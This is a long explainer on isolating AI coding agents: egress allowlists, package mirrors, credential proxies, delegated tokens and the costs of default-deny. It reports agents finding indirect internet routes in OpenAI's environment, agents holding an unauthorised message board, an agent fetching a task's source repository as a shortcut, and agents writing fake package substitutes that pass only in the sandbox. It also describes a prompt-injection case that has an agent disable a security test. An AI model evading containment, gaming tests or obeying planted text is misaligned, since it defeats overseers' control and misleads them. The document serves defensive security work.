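OpenAI is also narrowing outbound access, both direct and indirect, to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk workloads are allowed neither direct nor indirect internet access, and those that need web content may use only a cached service. Other research workloads may use the same service, including to fetch live pages, but only after case-by-case review. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services so that none offers an easier way around the boundary.

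Network gateways and independent firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries or creating new routes. OpenAI also blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers, which can open a cluster to outside traffic. Companies can easily overlook that an internal service may run under a cloud account that can edit firewall rules. If the package mirror runs under such an account, a compromised mirror could remove its own network restrictions.

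OpenAI aims to ensure that no single compromise of a workload or supporting service is enough to give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. A company can use its own graph to test the internet part of this aim. For each service on the agent's allowlist, it assumes that the agent controls only that service, adds the service's connections to what the agent can reach, and checks whether this now includes the open internet. The example above fails because of the mirror, but passes once the firewall restricts the mirror. This standard is more practical than the worst case, which few working companies could meet.

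On 20 September, a misconfigured name service gave an internal model limited internet access despite the new controls. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI responded with blocks at two independent layers and restricted lookups to approved domains and record types. OpenAI paused frontier training and resumed it on 1 October.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" in which agents keep their browsers and other tools but use stored, indexed web pages instead of the live internet. The environment still needs some outside connections, which 虎嗅网 lists as metrics, logs and identity checks. In OpenAI's tests, agents used a metrics service as an indirect route to the internet. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems it found, but Diario TI notes that outside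 evaluators have not verified every fix.

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that its test agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit or easier to detect could still exist. OpenAI continues to look for such routes, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that it uses models to search its systems for unintended connections and other weaknesses.

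### Four measures for package mirrors

GitLab gives four recommendations to companies whose agents use a package mirror:

1. **Block functions that build clients never use.** A client that installs packages only needs to download files. It has no reason to use the mirror's functions for administration, configuration or renewing access tokens.
2. **Restrict what the mirror can contact.** It should be able to reach the registries it serves and nothing else.
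3. **Monitor the mirror.** Its normal traffic is monotonous, with short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed. GitLab suggests alerts for long connections, large amounts of outgoing data, repeated requests for missing packages, and any use of administrative functions.
4. **Treat the mirror as internet-facing.** This applies to any internal service that an untrusted workload can contact, because whoever controls the workload can contact it too.

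Restricting the mirror's outbound connections probably gives the most protection for the least work. It is the only one of the four measures that reduces what the agent can reach indirectly, and it helps even against undiscovered flaws. A firewall outside the mirror has to enforce the restriction, because anyone who controls the mirror can change its settings.

Treating the mirror as internet-facing mainly means that the company installs updates sooner. Kovacs (2026), in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers began exploiting another Artifactory flaw days after its disclosure. Many companies patch internal servers more slowly than public ones, and a monthly maintenance window would be too late for a flaw like that.

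The alerts will need some tuning for agents. Language models sometimes invent package names, so a series of requests for nonexistent packages may just mean the coding agent is guessing. Calls to administrative functions are a better signal because no build requires them.

GitLab's list doesn't cover availability. On 4 July, sustained agent activity made OpenAI's mirror unavailable. In a company, a similar outage could also stop the billing team's builds if they depended on the same mirror. Limiting how many requests each client can make would help, as would giving the agents another source of packages.

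### Whether agents need a mirror at all

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the OpenAI agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for downloading software. He proposed that agents instead request packages from people, or from other agents outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a read-only location. OpenHands, which makes coding agents, also says in *Agent Sandboxing* that a sandbox should have no outbound path, even through a proxy. It recommends a private registry that holds only the packages the agents need.

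OpenAI provided the mirror because some workloads had to install packages during a run. The coding agent has the same need. To fix a bug, it may have to upgrade a library, try two versions to find out which one introduced the fault, or install a test tool that the project lists but the image lacks. Each package may require several others, and nobody can list them all before the agent has looked at the bug.

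OpenHands' private registry is still a service that agents contact over the network, and it could have flaws like any other, so the two sides are closer than they sound. The important difference is that a registry with a fixed set of packages doesn't need to contact the internet when an agent makes a request. For a fixed set of tests, OpenAI could have prepared most packages in advance, so Keirstead has a good case, and OpenAI's later decision to remove Artifactory supports his argument. His approach fits a company less well, because the tasks aren't fixed and each request would wait for somebody to approve it.

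A company has several options between a shared mirror and no packages. A **prebuilt image** contains the packages, as in the lab. A **frozen snapshot** is a read-only copy of a larger selection of packages, taken on a set date. A separate import job downloads and checks packages for the next snapshot. The job needs internet access, but the agents can't contact it, and the snapshot server has no outbound connections. Each agent fleet can also have **its own mirror**, which still downloads packages on request but doesn't serve other teams.

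| | Outbound connections | Can one run leave data for another? | When the agent needs a new package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mirror | Public registries, or the whole internet if nobody restricts it | Yes, across teams | Available immediately |
| Mirror per fleet | Public registries | Yes, within the fleet | Available immediately |
| Frozen snapshot | None | No, if it is read-only | Waits for the next snapshot |
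| Prebuilt image | No package service | No | Waits for the next image |

Mirrors that download on request store each new package when somebody first asks for it, so an agent that only has permission to download can still change what other runs find there. Giving each fleet its own mirror limits this effect to that fleet, but the company then has several mirrors to patch within days when a serious flaw is found.

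None of these options protects against a malicious package that the company itself imports. Snapshots have a small advantage, because a delay of a week or so gives other people time to discover a bad release. The delay also holds back security fixes, so the import job needs a fast route for urgent ones.

A sensible setup for the coding agent is an image containing the project's usual packages, plus a daily snapshot of most others. A team that can't wait a day for the next snapshot could have its own mirror, limited to the registries it uses. The shared mirror could then go back to serving ordinary builds.

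Alspach reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that some experts think tests of the most capable models may need to be air-gapped, meaning physically separate from outside networks. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler doubts that the benefit would justify making research teams work at data centres around the world, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (2026). A coding agent that reads live bug reports could not work behind an air gap.

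### Services that a company can't easily duplicate

Packages are easy to copy for each agent fleet because they are public files that rarely change once published. An identity provider or issue tracker is useful only if everybody shares it, so a company has to limit each fleet's connection to it instead of giving the fleet its own.

| Service | Where it can lead | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
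| Identity provider | Every system that accepts its logins | The harness obtains credentials, and the sandbox has no connection to the provider |
| Log store | Other teams' logs and the tools that process them | A collector accepts entries but never returns any |
| Artifact store | Build runners and servers that install its contents | The agent writes to its own area, and a separate job checks files before others can use them |
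| Model gateway | The model provider and any tools that run there | The gateway permits named models and removes requests for outside tools |
| Chat | Colleagues, outside guests and other automated accounts | The agent can post in one internal channel, with link previews off |
| Issue tracker | Customers, email and connected systems | The tool gateway permits comments only on the assigned issue |

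The company can often remove the agent's connection to the logging service, because the harness can collect logs from outside the sandbox, as Inspect does with command output. The log text can still be a risk when another model reads it. Help Net Security reports that AI systems at OpenAI handle the first review of almost all security alerts. In a company that does the same, text the coding agent writes to a log could enter the reviewing model's context and pose the same prompt injection risk as a bug report. The reviewing model should treat log text as untrusted and have few permissions.

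The artifact store matters because other systems trust its contents. If the coding agent can replace a file that a production server installs, the agent can affect that server without a network route to it. Checking files before release prevents this, provided the checking job also runs in a sandbox.

An agent could reach the internet through a model gateway, even though the gateway usually contacts only one or two providers. Many providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, and an agent could request these in an ordinary model call. The company's firewall would record only a permitted connection to the provider. Rules based on domain names can't distinguish these requests from other model calls, so the gateway has to inspect each request and refuse tools that the company hasn't approved.

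Chat servers may fetch a preview of any link in a message, so an agent can trigger a request to an outside site by posting a link. Turning previews off for the agent's account prevents this. If the chat product has no such setting, the tool gateway could block messages that contain links to sites outside the company.

The issue tracker is the hardest case because part of its purpose is to send text to outsiders. If customers can read the coding agent's comments, the agent can send text outside the company through the tracker, even if the tracker runs on the company's own servers and has no outbound connections. The company could make the agent's comments internal by default and have an employee publish the ones customers need.

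## Giving agents real credentials without exposing them

An agent can do harm through the systems it is supposed to use, for example by revealing too much in a comment to a customer. A lab can give its agents dummy accounts, but the company's coding agent has to change real repositories, comment on real customers' reports and sometimes query a real database. Even a perfect network boundary would not stop it from doing damage in those systems, because the boundary has to let it connect to them.

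OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent fixing a bug in a private repository. Text in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent might do both without contacting a forbidden host. OpenAI's remedy is a credential that lets the agent propose a change but not merge it, plus repository rules that block unsafe changes. A company therefore has to limit what each credential permits, as well as keep the agent from leaking it.

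### Three ways to supply a credential

The platform team creates a token on the code host and puts it in the agent's sandbox, in an environment variable or a file. The agent's program reads the token and sends it with each request. This works with almost any service. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys this way, unencrypted.

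Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that the agent can therefore both use the credential and reveal it. If a malicious bug report takes over the coding agent, the agent could post the token in a comment. An outsider could then use it until it expires or somebody revokes it. Revoking a token is harder when many workloads share it, as they did in OpenAI's research environment, because they all lose access together.

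Copies of the token also accumulate. *Caging the Agents* describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found credentials in shell start-up files, project settings and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

Some products keep secrets out of the model's context but not necessarily out of the sandbox. Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* describes a connection between 1Password and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that passes a secret to an approved process only while that process runs. This prevents accidental copies in prompts and source code. But if the process runs inside the sandbox, other code the agent writes may be able to read the secret from it.

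**Workload identity.** The platform gives the running program an identity, which the program exchanges for short-lived credentials. On a Kubernetes cluster, the steps are roughly these:

1. The platform team links the pod's service account, a named identity inside the cluster, to a role in the cloud provider's permission system.
2. Kubernetes gives the pod a short-lived, signed token that states which service account it runs under.
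3. The cloud provider checks the token and the link, and returns temporary credentials for the role.
4. The program uses those credentials, for example to call the model endpoint.

The sandbox then contains no long-lived key to steal. A compromised agent can still do anything the role permits, request new credentials for as long as the pod runs, and send the temporary ones to someone else, who can use them until they expire. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may leave valid tokens behind, while revoking a credential doesn't stop work already in progress, so a response team has to stop the task and revoke its credentials.

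Cloudflare also objects that many services don't support these identities, so a company has to build its own exchange service for them. For the coding agent, the method suits the cloud provider's model endpoint better than an outside supplier's issue tracker.

**A proxy or tool server can supply the credential for the agent.** The agent sends its request with no key or with a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks the request, adds the real key and forwards it. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) replaces the placeholder only after authorising the call. A tool server can carry out the whole action. For example, the agent asks to comment on an issue, and the server logs in to the tracker and posts the comment.

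A compromised agent can't leak the key, and the company can immediately cut off the agent's access at the proxy. Until the company does, the agent can make any request the proxy permits.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested this method on a vault made by their employer, Corvic AI. Code in the sandbox made a logged-in request to GitHub without holding a key, and there was no trace of a key in the responses from three test sites that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 security checks gave the expected result. One connection failed because the vault put the key in a request header and the provider expected it in the web address, so a company should test each service it connects.

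The researchers also gave each of eight threats a score out of 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, but the difference between the two reductions is plausible because a vault hides a key without changing what the key permits.

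The healthcare deployment runs its proxy as a sidecar, a second container in the agent's own pod, which adds the keys and limits the rate and size of requests. However, gVisor and Kata isolate whole pods, so their stronger boundary does not separate the sidecar from the agent. A proxy in a separate pod gives better protection, provided that it can identify which agent is making each request.

| Method | What a compromised agent can pass to an outsider | What it can still do itself | Main drawback |
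|---|---|---|---|
| Token in the sandbox | A token that may work for months | Anything the token permits | Someone has to replace tokens regularly |
| Workload identity | Credentials that soon expire | Anything the role permits | Many services don't support it |
| Proxy or tool server | No key, if the proxy works as intended | Any request the proxy permits | One component holds many keys |

A company can combine the last two methods. The coding agent's sandbox would hold no keys and no cloud identity, while the tool gateway would use its own workload identity to fetch keys from a secret store. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets away from agents this way but doesn't list this among its mandatory controls. It should be mandatory for an agent that reads text from strangers and can write to a code host.

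### Acting for a user

The agent's permissions rarely match those of the person who gives it work. Suppose a developer may write to repositories 1 to 10, and the coding agent may write to 9, 10 and 11. Under delegated authority, the agent may do only what both of them may do:

{1, 2, …, 10} ∩ {9, 10, 11} = {9, 10}

| Credential that the code host receives | Repositories the agent can write to |
|---|---|
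| The agent's own | 9, 10, 11 |
| The developer's own | 1 to 10 |
| A delegated one, limited to the overlap | 9, 10 |
| A delegated one, limited to the repository with the bug | 9 |

If the agent used its own credential, the developer could ask it to change repository 11, which the developer isn't allowed to change. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. If the agent used the developer's credential, a malicious bug report could affect eight repositories that the agent was never meant to touch.

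OAuth is the standard that most business applications use to let one program act for a person. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define an extension to it that can produce a delegated credential. With the coding agent, an exchange could work like this:

1. The developer signs in and assigns the bug. The tool gateway receives one token that identifies the developer and another that identifies the agent.
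2. The gateway sends both to the company's authorization server, names the code host as the target and asks for write access to repository 9.
3. The server validates both tokens, applies the company's policy and issues a new token. The new token names the developer as its subject and the agent as the "actor".
4. The code host reads both names and decides whether to permit the change.

The standard leaves it to the server's policy to determine what the new token permits, so someone at the company has to write the rule that finds the overlap between the two sets of permissions, or make sure that the code host does this. If the gateway sends only the developer's token, the agent impersonates the developer. The code host then treats the request as the developer's, and the agent could get access to all ten repositories.

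When one agent passes work to another, the new token can list the earlier agents, but Jones and colleagues tell services to ignore that list when deciding on access. A limit on the first agent can therefore disappear unless the server narrows the token at every exchange. Cancelling the original token doesn't normally cancel the new one, which is a good reason to keep token lifetimes short. One example token in their standard lasts 60 seconds.

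GitHub already enforces the overlap through a token it issues after a user authorises the agent's app. According to GitHub, if the app has write access to a repository but the user has only read access, the app can only read it on that user's behalf. The audit log lists the user as the actor and records that the request came through an app. Apps can also use an installation token, whose access depends only on the app's own permissions. An agent that uses this token to serve every developer has the confused deputy problem again, unless the company's own software first checks each developer's permissions.

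Support elsewhere is uneven. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal and not yet a standard, notes that existing OAuth specifications represent delegated agents inconsistently across token types. An outside supplier's application may also grant an agent access without the customer company noticing. In SC Media's *No more blind trust*, Aaron Parecki of the identity company Okta explains that the customer's log shows the user signing in, but not the application issuing a token to the agent. Cross App Access, an OAuth extension that Okta supports, sends such grants through the customer's identity provider. According to the article, the extension has 25 early adopters, so a company should check whether its issue tracker is among them.

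Delegation also requires a user, and the platform has to pick the right one. For the coding agent, that is the developer who assigned the bug, not the customer who reported it. If the agent starts automatically when a report arrives, nobody has delegated anything. Microsoft's *Agent identity* describes a separate flow for unattended work, in which the agent acts under its own authority. Only the agent's own permissions then limit what it can do, so they should be narrower than those for attended work.

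The choice of whose identity an agent uses can differ from tool to tool. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent on Google Cloud that makes one query on the employee's behalf but uses its own identity in Google's data warehouse. In the same system, a backend service sends email after approval. The coding agent could likewise change code on the developer's behalf but download packages under its own identity.

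### Who controls the link on each cloud

Workload identity links a service account to a cloud role, and whoever can edit that link can give an agent more access. Podala Narasimha notes that each provider stores the link in a different place and that a different team may therefore control it. The last column below is an inference from those storage locations, and companies divide the work differently.

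| Provider and method | Where the company declares the link | Team likely to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon EKS, IAM Roles for Service Accounts (IRSA) | The role's trust policy in IAM, AWS's permission system | Cloud permissions team |
| Amazon EKS, Pod Identity | An association in EKS | Cluster team |
| Azure AKS | A federated credential in Entra, Microsoft's identity service | Corporate identity team |
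| Google GKE | An IAM policy that names the Kubernetes identity | Whoever administers the Google Cloud project |

Even within AWS, the two methods can put different teams in charge. AWS's *Amazon EKS Pod Identity* explains that under IRSA, the older method, cluster administrators have to coordinate with IAM administrators and update the trust policy whenever they use a role in a new cluster. Large companies reach these policies' size limit and have to duplicate roles. With Pod Identity, cluster administrators need no privileged IAM operations. This is faster but removes a second team's review, so the company should limit which roles the cluster team can assign to agents.

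Microsoft's agent identities add another component to protect, the shared "blueprint" they are created from. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), the blueprint holds the credentials, while each agent identity holds the permissions. Someone who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to act as every agent linked to it. A separate blueprint for each fleet would limit the damage.

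Podala Narasimha recommends that the platform team own the link on all three clouds and manage it through configuration files. Otherwise, an agent that can edit its own namespace might widen its cloud permissions. The agent also shouldn't be able to start pods in a namespace with more powerful service accounts, because Kubernetes normally lets whoever creates a pod choose any service account in that namespace.

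### Systems that accept only a shared password

The old database server accepts a username and password that several applications share. It doesn't support workload identity or delegated users. A tool server can hold the password outside the sandbox and offer the agent a few fixed actions, such as looking up an order by its number.

The database can't distinguish one user from another, so the tool server has to check the developer's and the agent's permissions before each query. It also has to record who made the query, because the database's own log will show only the shared account. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* describes the same problem with static keys in newer systems.

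If the database allows it, the company should create a separate account for the tool server, with read access to only the tables it needs. The company can then lock that account after an incident without stopping the billing system. Some old systems have only one account, with full rights. A flaw in the tool server could then expose everything, so it may be safer to let the agent query a regularly updated copy of the data.

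Administrators often manage old servers through SSH, an encrypted command-line connection, and a web proxy can't add a password to that connection. Jin and colleagues describe a broker that carries out the SSH action itself, so the agent never holds the key. The broker is a prototype, and their paper describes how they plan to evaluate it, so a company shouldn't yet depend on it for an important server.

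### Whether a narrow agent needs a sandbox

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, argues that the term "sandbox" has little meaning for many company agents. It distinguishes local agents, such as a coding assistant that uses a developer's personal credentials, from shared agents that a company builds for a specific task. Shared agents affect the world only through their tools, which Octopus considers typical web services that companies can protect with existing security policies.

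For an agent with a few fixed tools, limiting its credentials generally reduces the potential damage more than isolating it in a microVM. For example, an agent might only be able to read new bug reports and assign them to teams, without ever running code. If a malicious report takes control of it, the agent can send reports to the wrong teams. A microVM wouldn't prevent that, but limiting the agent's credential to new reports would reduce the damage by keeping it from reassigning older ones.

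However, the argument depends on what the agent's software can do, not only on its assigned task. Octopus Deploy's *Claude Agent Step security and compliance* covers a product that runs Claude Code during a software release. Even for agents that only need to call outside services, Octopus advises putting the whole process in a sandbox with a minimal network allowlist and no access to the machine's files. It calls a dedicated, isolated machine the strongest boundary available. This advice is consistent with the company's general argument if the narrow agent in that argument can't run commands, since Claude Code can run them even when its task doesn't require it.

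A tool can also do more than its name suggests. A database tool might accept any query the agent writes, and a tool for running reports might execute a script. NVIDIA warns that checks in the agent's software can't track what happens after a tool starts another program. A tool that runs code from the agent therefore needs its own sandbox, even if the agent that calls it doesn't. In most of the examples Octopus Deploy cites, the tools run in a sandbox.

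Ordinary access controls usually judge each call separately, so they can miss a dangerous combination. Podala Narasimha adopts a rule of thumb that serious harm typically requires untrusted text, access to sensitive data or actions, and a way to send data out or change something, all in one session. A support agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their accounts and replies by email meets all three conditions, even if every tool is well secured. A sandbox wouldn't help much either. The company could have an employee approve each reply, or restrict the agent to the account of the customer who wrote.

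Octopus's argument doesn't apply to the coding agent because that agent has to run the code it writes. It therefore needs a sandbox as well as narrow credentials.

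## What default-deny costs legitimate agent work

A default-deny policy will sometimes block a request that the coding agent needs to fix its bug (a false denial). The agent may then fail, spend money on retries, or wait until somebody changes the policy. How often false denials happen depends mostly on how well the company's allowlist matches the work.

### How to make an allowlist

CISA's advice to try a network policy in permissive mode first also applies here. For a coding agent, the process might look like this:

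1. The platform team runs the egress proxy in log-only mode. The proxy forwards every request and records the ones it would have refused.
2. The team groups the destinations by type of task, such as fixing a Python bug or upgrading a Java library, and writes a list for each.
3. The proxy starts to enforce the lists.
4. When a block stops legitimate work, somebody reviews it and may add an exception for that task, repository or group.
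5. Each exception has an expiry date. If the logs show no use by then, the team removes it.

*Agentic Workflow Firewall*, the manual for one of GitHub's tools, describes a proxy that logs both permitted and blocked requests, which provides the data for the first step. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which covers sandboxes for training a model, describes a similar log-only mode and an order for the rules: specific allow and deny rules first, then presets for common package registries, and finally the default deny. This order lets a team block one path on a registry that the preset would otherwise open.

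The log shows what the agent contacted, which may include hosts it didn't need, so the team shouldn't simply copy it into the allowlist. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, includes a test of Claude Opus 5 with the network open. The agent contacted code hosts in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 runs it downloaded the repository that the task came from. The benchmark's designers wanted to prevent such shortcuts, but in a log these downloads look like ordinary visits to a code host.

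Log-only mode also leaves the agent without a network boundary. While it is on, the company should give the agent only bug reports written by employees and credentials with few permissions. Otherwise, a malicious report could send the agent to an attacker's site, and that site would then become a candidate for the allowlist.

People who review exceptions have the same problem, because an agent's convincing reason for needing a site may come from text a stranger wrote. Reviewers should look at the task and the command behind the request. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent makes this fairly easy by adding a warning to the pull request (the proposed code change) that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

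Expiry dates stop the list from growing forever, but they also cause some false denials. A tool the company uses once a year for its tax software will look unused for eleven months. The team could ask the repository's owner before removing an entry like that.

### Why agents are harder to observe than ordinary services

Unlike a billing system, the coding agent chooses its destinations while it works, so the log of past tasks leaves out some destinations that future tasks will need. If tasks are independent and a fraction *p* of them needs a certain destination, the chance that it never appears in *n* observed tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

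Suppose one task in 1,000 needs a particular test tool's download site. After 1,000 observed tasks, there is still a 37% chance that the site hasn't appeared in the log. If there are 200 such sites, about 74 will be missing from the log, and an allowlist built from it will block about 7% of later tasks. After 3,000 observed tasks, about 10 sites will be missing, and the allowlist will block about 1% of later tasks.

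These inputs are illustrative, but they show that a company should measure its log-only period in tasks rather than weeks. A pilot running ten tasks a day would need most of a year to reach 3,000. By then, the developers would probably have started using new libraries.

### The lists that coding agents come with

Vendors have already compiled some of the allowlists. Their coding agents come either with a preset allowlist enabled or with no internet access and a preset allowlist that users can switch on.

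| | When the agent starts work | Preset list | Who can add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Preset list on | Package and container registries, certificate authorities, browser downloads | Organisation owners, and repository administrators unless an owner forbids it |
| OpenAI Codex cloud | No internet access | 71 domains for source code, packages and development tools (May 2026) | Whoever configures the environment |
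| Claude Code cloud sessions | Preset list on | Package registries and other common domains | The environment's owner |

OpenAI promises to keep its list up to date, but it also tells users in *Agent internet access* to expect "some trial and error" in finding the right domains. The list includes google.com, microsoft.com and github.com. Entries this broad prevent many false denials, but they also leave open the route through a stranger's repository.

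The allowlists don't cover all of an agent's traffic. GitHub's firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command line, not to MCP servers or setup steps. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, traffic to connected tools and to GitHub bypasses the session's allowlist. A company that tightens its allowlist may therefore see fewer false denials than it expected, because some traffic is never checked against it.

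A preset also has to match the agent. In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* for an early version of OpenShell described a default policy that fully covered Claude Code, partly covered OpenCode, and didn't cover Codex at all. Without a custom policy, the proxy blocked Codex from calling its own model. This kind of false denial does little harm because it affects every run, so somebody finds it on the first day.

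The products differ in how much upkeep they need. GitHub lets an organisation write one list for all its repositories. Repositories can add entries but can't remove any, so the company should leave out entries that only one team needs. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, each environment has its own list, and there is no central one. An owner can share one environment with the whole organisation, which gives everyone who uses it the same list.

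### The arithmetic of false denials

If a task needs *k* destinations and the allowlist contains each one independently with probability *c*, the probability that none is blocked is *c*^*k*.

| Destinations per task | *c* = 98% | *c* = 99.5% | *c* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% | 95% |

An allowlist with 98% coverage blocks one task in three when each task needs 20 destinations. For 95% of those tasks to run undisturbed, the list needs coverage of about 99.7%. When few tasks hit a block, the blocked share is roughly *k*(1 − *c*), where *k* is the number of destinations per task and *c* is the list's coverage. Halving the number of destinations therefore helps about as much as halving the share of destinations the list misses. A task with 5 destinations and 98% coverage has almost the same chance of running undisturbed as one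 with 20 destinations and 99.5% coverage.

Default-deny can take up considerable staff time. If a company runs 1,000 tasks a day, each task contacts 20 destinations, and the allowlist covers 98% of destinations, about 332 tasks will hit a block. If a quarter of those need ten minutes of a person's time, the company spends about 14 hours a day on them, or nearly two full-time employees. At 99.5% coverage, the total falls to about 4 hours a day.

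All of these inputs are illustrative. There seems to be no published measurement of *c* or *k* for a company's agents, although a company could calculate both from its proxy logs. The daily total would fall as the team adds missing destinations, because later tasks that need them would no longer be blocked. It would rise again when a team adopts a new programming language.

Independence is the weakest assumption, since the destinations a task needs tend to go together. A Python task needs several Python sites, and the platform team has probably listed either most of them or few. At the same coverage, 98% of tasks would run undisturbed if each task's 20 destinations were either all listed or all missing, but only 60% would if no task lacked more than one. Assuming independence gives 67%, which is close to the lower figure.

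In a more realistic case, nine tasks in ten use established languages and have every destination listed, while the tenth uses a new language and has only 80% listed. Average coverage is still 98%. About 90% of tasks run undisturbed, but nearly all the tasks in the new language hit a block, with an average of four destinations missing. The company's total costs fall, but one team can hardly use the agent. That team may well ask for the firewall to be switched off, so the platform team should track blocked tasks by group as well as on average.

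### Failed tasks and extra tokens

The arithmetic counts tasks that hit a block, but an agent can sometimes work around one. It might find a package in the local cache or write a few lines of code instead of installing a library. Measuring how much a policy hinders legitimate work requires running the same tasks with and without the policy.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Each model ran in a coding harness and tried every task three times under each of three policies. The first policy gave the agent administrator rights and open network access. The second removed the administrator rights. The third also limited network access to a fixed allowlist, made most of the file system read-only and restricted privileges further. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they found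 out when a command failed.

Under the strictest policy, all 12 models solved fewer tasks and cost more. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost, but its success rate fell by 18.0 points. The ranking of the models is uncertain because each task was attempted only three times, but chance is unlikely to explain why costs rose for every model.

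A company pays for failed attempts too, so cost per solved task is a better measure than cost per attempt. The strictest policy raised Luna's cost per solved task by about 55% and Grok's by about 193%. The increase can matter for heavy users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there was using more than $600 of model output a day in August, at list prices. An increase of 16% to 167% on $600 would be about $100 to $1,000 a day per person. Those researchers use agents far more than most companies' developers do, and restrictions may affect their work differently.

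The network allowlist probably caused only part of these losses. Davidovich and colleagues give results for each policy for two of the models:

| Model and its usual harness | Policy | Tasks solved | Cost of 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | Open | 71.9% | $13.28 |
| | No administrator rights | 56.6% | $14.25 |
| | Strictest | 53.9% | $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | Open | 82.0% | $46.20 |
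| | No administrator rights | 73.0% | $81.59 |
| | Strictest | 74.9% | $123.49 |

Of the 18.0 points Luna lost in total, 15.3 came when the agents lost administrator rights, before any network restriction applied. Grok lost 9.0 points at that step and then regained 1.9. The additional loss from the allowlist and the other restrictions was small for both models. The order of the steps may hide some of the network restrictions' effect, because they can't lower the score on a task that already fails without administrator rights. About half of each model's cost increase, however, came with the strictest policy.

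*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect, with network isolation lowering the share of legitimate work that agents completed by 24.5 percentage points. The benchmark used 23 coding tasks, six harnesses and one model, GLM-5.2. The tasks contained planted attacks, so some of the agents' difficulties may not occur in normal work. Its network isolation settings also include switching off network access entirely, while Davidovich and colleagues kept a list of permitted sites. The two results are compatible if most of the lost work comes from having no network at all and a reasonable allowlist avoids much of that loss. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

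Some work becomes impossible under a strict policy. Davidovich and colleagues found a way to solve 82 of the 89 tasks under the strictest one, but 32 of those needed a different solution from the benchmark's own. The other seven required something that the policy forbids. Those seven can explain at most 7.9 points of any model's loss. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points, so it must have lost at least 10 on tasks that were still possible. (A few automatic checks also rejected valid solutions under the strict policy, which slightly exaggerates the losses.)

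The agents seldom gave up early. Most of the extra failures were runs that reached the time limit or finished with a wrong solution. An agent that spends an hour trying to work around a blocked site uses tokens and still leaves the bug unfixed, when reporting the block immediately would have cost the company very little.

Blocking a legitimate download can also lead an agent to write code that only appears to work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that agents that couldn't download a package sometimes made a substitute for it. Their code passed its tests in the sandbox, then failed in a clean container because the substitute wasn't part of the submitted change. A company can catch this by testing every change in a fresh environment before a developer reviews it. Without that test, the failure appears days later, and probably nobody connects it with the proxy's false denial.

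False denials can make an agent less safe as well as less useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other ways to complete a task that isn't. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their unauthorised message board were ones that none of its models had ever solved. An agent working on an ordinary bug is less likely to go that far, but blocking something it needs gives it a reason to test the boundary.

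Clear error messages should reduce both problems. Anthropic's cloud sessions send GitHub traffic through a proxy that refuses GraphQL requests, so the standard commands for working with issues and pull requests fail, even in a repository the agent is allowed to use. The error message explains the restriction and names another interface that works, so the agent can switch after one failed attempt. A company can return similar messages from its own proxy and give the agent a way to stop and report what it needs.

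### Approval requests

A company can avoid some false denials by asking a person to decide each unlisted request. This works only if there are few requests, because people stop reading them when there are many. Anthropic's users approved about 93% of permission requests, which could mean that most of the requests were harmless or that many users weren't checking. Anthropic also reports that users pay less attention to each request as the number grows.

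Default-deny can reduce approval requests. If a sandbox already prevents a command from reaching other files or unknown sites, the user doesn't need to approve the command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic doesn't say how it measured this or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, and some of the reduction must come from limits on file access rather than network access. Even so, a company that compares default-deny with step-by-step approval should count the saved prompts as a benefit.

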